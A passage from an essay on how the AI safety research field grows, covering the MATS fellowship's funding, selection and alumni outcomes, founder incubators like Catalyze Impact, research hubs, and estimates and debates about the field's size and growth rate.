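The founder then has to hire people and learn to manage them. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes a 2026 residency in which some participants spent the summer as chiefs of staff at new and growing organisations. Halcyon has asked MATS fellows to search its database of several thousand contacts for people who might suit the organisations it supports.

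If the first year goes well, a grant's renewal can be several times the size of the original. MATS is the best-documented example, although the idea came from students, not a funder.

### How MATS grew

Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, traces MATS to a $250,000 grant in 2019, when it was a side project of students connected with the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative. The funder's description of the grant, reproduced by Longterm Wiki, mentions student research and a speaker series run by two Stanford teachers who taught a course called "Preventing Human Extinction", but not a training programme for AI researchers. The first MATS cohort began two years later, with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. The grant is a good example of backing capable people early, but the grantmaker could hardly have foreseen the result.

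For the second cohort, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants to BERI, then the programme's fiscal sponsor. They came to $1,008,127, according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program*. By the fifth cohort, MATS (2024) had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. The table combines these records with Kidd's admission rates and the application numbers in MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*

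| Cohort | Completed applications | Fellows or offers | Admission rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, winter 2021–22 | No open applications | 5 | – |
| Second, summer 2022 | – | – | 33% |
| Fifth, winter 2023–24 | – | 63 | – |
| Eighth, summer 2025 | 1,454 | About 100 | About 7% (4.3% counting unfinished applications) |
| Tenth, summer 2026 | 2,210 | About 120 | About 5% |

The MATS fellowship provides most of what a new researcher lacks. In autumn 2026, it offered ten weeks with a mentor and a research manager, a desk in Berkeley or London, housing, meals, and monthly budgets of $5,000 for living expenses and $8,000 for compute (MATS, 2026). The compute budget totals about $18,000 over the ten weeks, compared with the $10,000 a Buterin fellow gets for research expenses. More than 80% of MATS fellows continue for another six to twelve months. MATS has also increased its intake from two cohorts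 a year to three.

Selecting the tenth cohort's 120 people from 2,210 applicants took several steps. A language model first removed applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then scored the rest, and about 600 went on to apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. For experimental work, research skills made up half of the score, technical skills 35% and soft skills 15%. These weights make sense for choosing researchers but are poorly suited to finding managers, which may be one reason the field trains so many more researchers than it can supervise.

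### What the alumni figures show

MATS says that 80% of the alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active start-ups in the field, including Apollo Research, Timaeus and Theorem. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reported that 78% of respondents to an earlier survey were doing alignment research or closely related work, though only 46% of those invited had replied. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* found that 61% of one group worked on safety full-time within five months, and another 22% did some safety-related work.

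These figures describe what alumni did, not what MATS changed. A programme that admits one applicant in twenty, and chooses those with the best research records, would probably have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. Let c be the cost of a place, s the share of fellows who go into safety work, and s₀ the share of the same fellows who would have done so anyway. Each extra person in the field then costs

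c ÷ (s − s₀)

Kidd, who runs MATS, put the cost of an additional place at $40,800. If 80% of fellows go on to work in the field and 20% would have done so anyway, each extra person added to the field costs $68,000. If 50% would have done so anyway, the cost is $136,000, and if 70% would have, it is $408,000. The calculation leaves out the cost of extensions and any benefit from helping people who would have joined anyway to start sooner or do better research.

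The alumni of other fellowships are one possible comparison group. A rough manual check of 647 alumni of nine programmes, about a third of them from MATS, found that the share working in safety was close to MATS's own figure. If programmes with different mentors and budgets all have about the same share of alumni in safety work, the participants' existing interest in safety probably explains much of it. But all nine programmes are selective, so comparing them can't show what happens to people no programme admits.

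MATS's *C3 — Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 31 of the 33 sixth-cohort fellows who stayed for an extension later published at least one paper, compared with 26 of the 42 who left after the main programme. The extra months presumably helped, but fellows compete for extensions, so those who stayed may have been stronger researchers to begin with.

A fairer test would compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff, as with the Long-Term Future Fund's scores. Mentors already rank their applicants and put some on a waiting list, so MATS would only need to find out what both groups did later.

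In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of the 123 respondents said the programme had improved their research or technical skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CVs, 24 that it had given them professional connections, and 21 that a mentor's reference had helped. MATS treats the results as an upper bound on its impact, since successful alumni were more likely to reply. Better CVs and references also do less for the field than new skills, because if the number of jobs is fixed, they mainly change who gets them.

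The evidence is stronger for some of the organisations that alumni founded. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, thinks Apollo almost certainly would not exist without MATS, and he has little reason to exaggerate. Apollo now employs people who might otherwise have had nowhere to work.

### Incubators and founder programmes

Catalyze Impact designed its incubator to address a shortage of jobs. In late 2023 it argued that existing organisations were not growing fast enough, so good researchers worked alone or left the field. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* proposed to bring 20 researchers and entrepreneurs together for three months, one online and two in London. Participants would work on assignments in pairs to find out whether they could work together, choose co-founders, and present their plans to donors at the end.

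The planned budget was $635,000, or almost $32,000 per participant. The largest items were accommodation ($149,000), stipends ($146,000) and the team's salaries ($139,000). By spring 2024, Catalyze had raised only about $130,000 and was planning a modified version of the programme, which it ran the following winter.

More than 200 people applied to the programme and 11 organisations took part, according to a 2025 Catalyze job advertisement. Participants said the programme had either made their organisation possible or saved them an average of 11 months. By then Catalyze had changed its diagnosis, saying that funding existed but the field lacked talented founders.

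Catalyze had set clear targets in advance, which few programmes do. One was that at least 30% of the organisations, or four of the 11, would each raise more than $1 million within a year. The three it later picked as promising had raised nearly $190,000, $110,000 and $15,000 in their first months. Catalyze Impact has since said that most of the roughly 15 organisations it has helped raised six- or seven-figure sums, but it is unclear from this how many passed $1 million. Coordinal Research, which had raised the $110,000, planned to automate parts of safety research. In May 2026 one of its founders published a postmortem, which suggests that the organisation had closed little more than a year after the programme ended.

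Several other programmes have started since. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* invites people to bring a friend and work on a real problem for five days, because agreeing to a week is much easier than agreeing to found an organisation. Constellation, a research hub in Berkeley, runs a six-month residency for teams that have already formed. Seldon Labs supports companies that work on AI security. Donors invested in Seldon Labs itself through Manifund, so they may get some of their money back to give away again.

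| Programme | Length and place | Support | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyze pilot | About three months, partly in London | Co-founders, mentors, meetings with donors | 11 organisations |
| BlueDot Incubator Week | Five days, San Francisco | Expenses and up to $200,000 in grants | 50 participants so far |
| Constellation Founders Residency | Six months, Berkeley | Desks, help with hiring, introductions to funders | 3 to 6 teams per cohort |
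| Seldon's second batch | January to April 2026, San Francisco | In-person programme for start-ups | 5 to 10 teams planned |
| MATS founding track | Ten weeks, with a possible extension | Stipend, mentor and desk | New in autumn 2026 |

Most of these programmes are too young for anyone to know how many of their organisations will last. They also tend to count money raised as success. Catalyze's other target, at least four papers at leading conferences within two years, would be slightly better evidence of the work's quality.

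### Shared offices and research hubs

Constellation's case for working in Berkeley is based on the economics of clusters. When similar organisations are close together, people can change jobs without moving house, founders meet possible recruits at lunch, and each new arrival makes the place more useful to the next. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which hosted Catalyze's participants, is a similar hub, as are FAR Labs and Mox.

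Office space is cheap compared with a founder's other costs. Catalyze expected to pay $41,000 for office and event space for two months, or about $1,000 per participant per month. Housing would have cost more than $3,700. Founders benefit from a hub mainly by being around people who might advise, hire or fund them. Kidd thinks expanding MATS would have been hard without a workshop that Lightcone Infrastructure held in the winter of 2021–22, where he met the right people.

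This gives people in hubs an advantage over everyone else. Grantmakers visit these offices regularly, so a founder with a desk in Berkeley can correct a bad first impression in person, while an equally good founder in Nairobi has to rely on a form. People who share an office may also come to share opinions about which projects are worth starting. Remote programmes avoid some of these problems and cost less. One of them, SPAR, recently took about 300 part-time participants, roughly three times as many as a MATS cohort, and paid no stipends. Kidd expects its participants' research to have less impact on average, but nobody has compared the two programmes' alumni over several years.

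### How many people work in the field

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that about 1,100 people worked on AI safety, counting two half-time workers as one. About 600 did technical research and 500 did other work, such as governance and advocacy. The corresponding estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. The method was to search for organisations that focus on the risks of highly capable AI or do significant work on them, estimate the number of relevant staff at each, and add up the estimates.

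Readers objected that the list left out dozens of organisations, and the author promised to add the ones they named. A grantmaker at Coefficient Giving thought the estimate also missed many safety researchers at universities and AI companies. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites a much broader estimate from 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major risks from AI.

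Such counts can also be too high. A reader of the 2022 version, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, looked up five people listed by one research centre. Another centre's total already included one of them, and another of the five didn't seem to work on safety. The author also cut the number for Epoch from ten to four.

The two totals imply growth of about 40% a year from 2022 to 2025, though some of the increase may come from a more thorough search. The Crux Project puts growth at 25% a year and counts 68 active technical organisations, so each has about nine researchers on average.

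If half of the 2,000 or more people expected to finish fellowships in 2026 wanted full-time jobs at new organisations averaging nine people, the field would need about 110 more organisations in one year. Existing nonprofits, governments and AI companies will hire many of these people, but even a tenth as many new organisations would need 11 founders who can manage people.

### Whether the field should grow faster

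Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, argued that training programmes and founders were the field's main constraints. He wanted the field to become 10 to 100 times larger within eight years. The number of researchers was growing by about 25% a year, which would produce only a sixfold increase in that time. A tenfold increase would require annual growth of 33%, and a hundredfold increase would require 78%.

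Kidd attributed the shortage partly to researchers having more prestige, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers than people who build organisations. He also thought that the cautious, theoretical people who worry most about AI are seldom the type to start companies, and that grantmakers had sometimes deliberately held back young organisations. He acknowledged that, as a founder, he had an interest in the matter. MATS and Catalyze also have an interest, since they offer a remedy for the shortage they describe, though they had seen many applicants before they reached their conclusions.

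Scott Alexander's list of five organisations that could each use another $10 million points to a shortage of money instead. The two positions may both be right, because an established organisation with good managers may need only money, while an important idea can't use money until it has a founder. Funding established organisations doesn't create new ones, and an incubator that creates new ones increases competition for donors.

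A more basic objection is that fast growth can damage the field. In the comments on Kidd's article, someone who recruits for Lightcone Infrastructure warned that large training programmes attract people who mainly want the prestige or the salary. Kidd had suggested that funders could set high standards and turn such people away. The critic replied that rejected people instead learn what evaluators look for, and that some press for lower standards, as has happened at elite universities. Kidd said he had felt little such pressure at MATS.

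They also disagreed about whether MATS fellows had got better or worse. Kidd pointed to higher coding scores, better ratings from mentors and the falling admission rate. The critic thought that the typical fellow had got steadily worse and that half of fellows could not explain why AI might be an existential risk. A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts thought this was "somewhat true", although most fellows in the eighth were very concerned about the risk. The participant remembered more outstanding people in the fourth cohort, but also more very weak ones.

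Both sides could be right, because they value different things. MATS increasingly selects for skill in machine learning, while its critics care more about whether fellows can work out which problems matter. The admission rate can't settle the disagreement, because it also falls when a programme attracts more weak applicants. Another commenter suggested that the change happened because most of the people who had thought about AI risk for years joined the early cohorts, leaving few for later ones.

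The same skills are valuable to companies that build more powerful AI. One commenter helped the Machine Intelligence Research Institute recruit people at workshops from 2018 to 2020. Their clearest effect on anyone was that one participant left a job in another field to work on making OpenAI's models more capable. Such cases seem to be a small minority. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* found three alumni working on AI capabilities, and the check of nine fellowships found that about 4.5% of participants worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. But many more alumni work on safety inside those companies. Whether that is a success depends on whether one thinks their work makes AI models safer or mainly helps to sell them.

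New organisations can go wrong in a similar way. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* wrote that a start-up eventually learns from its customers whether its product is any good, while a safety nonprofit mostly learns what funders and AI companies like. Another feared that incubators would produce a fifth evaluations company instead of starting neglected work. Kidd replied to similar worries that he knew of about 150 organisations that promoted AI safety, and only two companies from the field that sold training data to AI developers. His critic expected many more such companies within a year or two, and offered to bet on how the organisations Kidd admired would look in five years.

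Fast growth also carries a financial risk. An organisation that doubles its staff on the strength of one donor's promises can be left with salaries to pay and no grant to cover them, as some were when FTX collapsed. Holding back every new organisation would sacrifice too much to avoid this, since a grant that covers a second year, or a smaller first team, would give much of the same protection.

Some of the sceptics wanted more founders, but only experienced ones. One thought founding an organisation was a bad first job in AI safety, because a founder has to make difficult judgements without a mentor and may not learn for years that those judgements were wrong. This commenter struggled to think of a successful organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder, though another asked whether Apollo had had one when it started. On this view, Ines is a better candidate than most,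 since she has already run the experiment her organisation depends on. She would still do well to find a co-founder who has managed people before.
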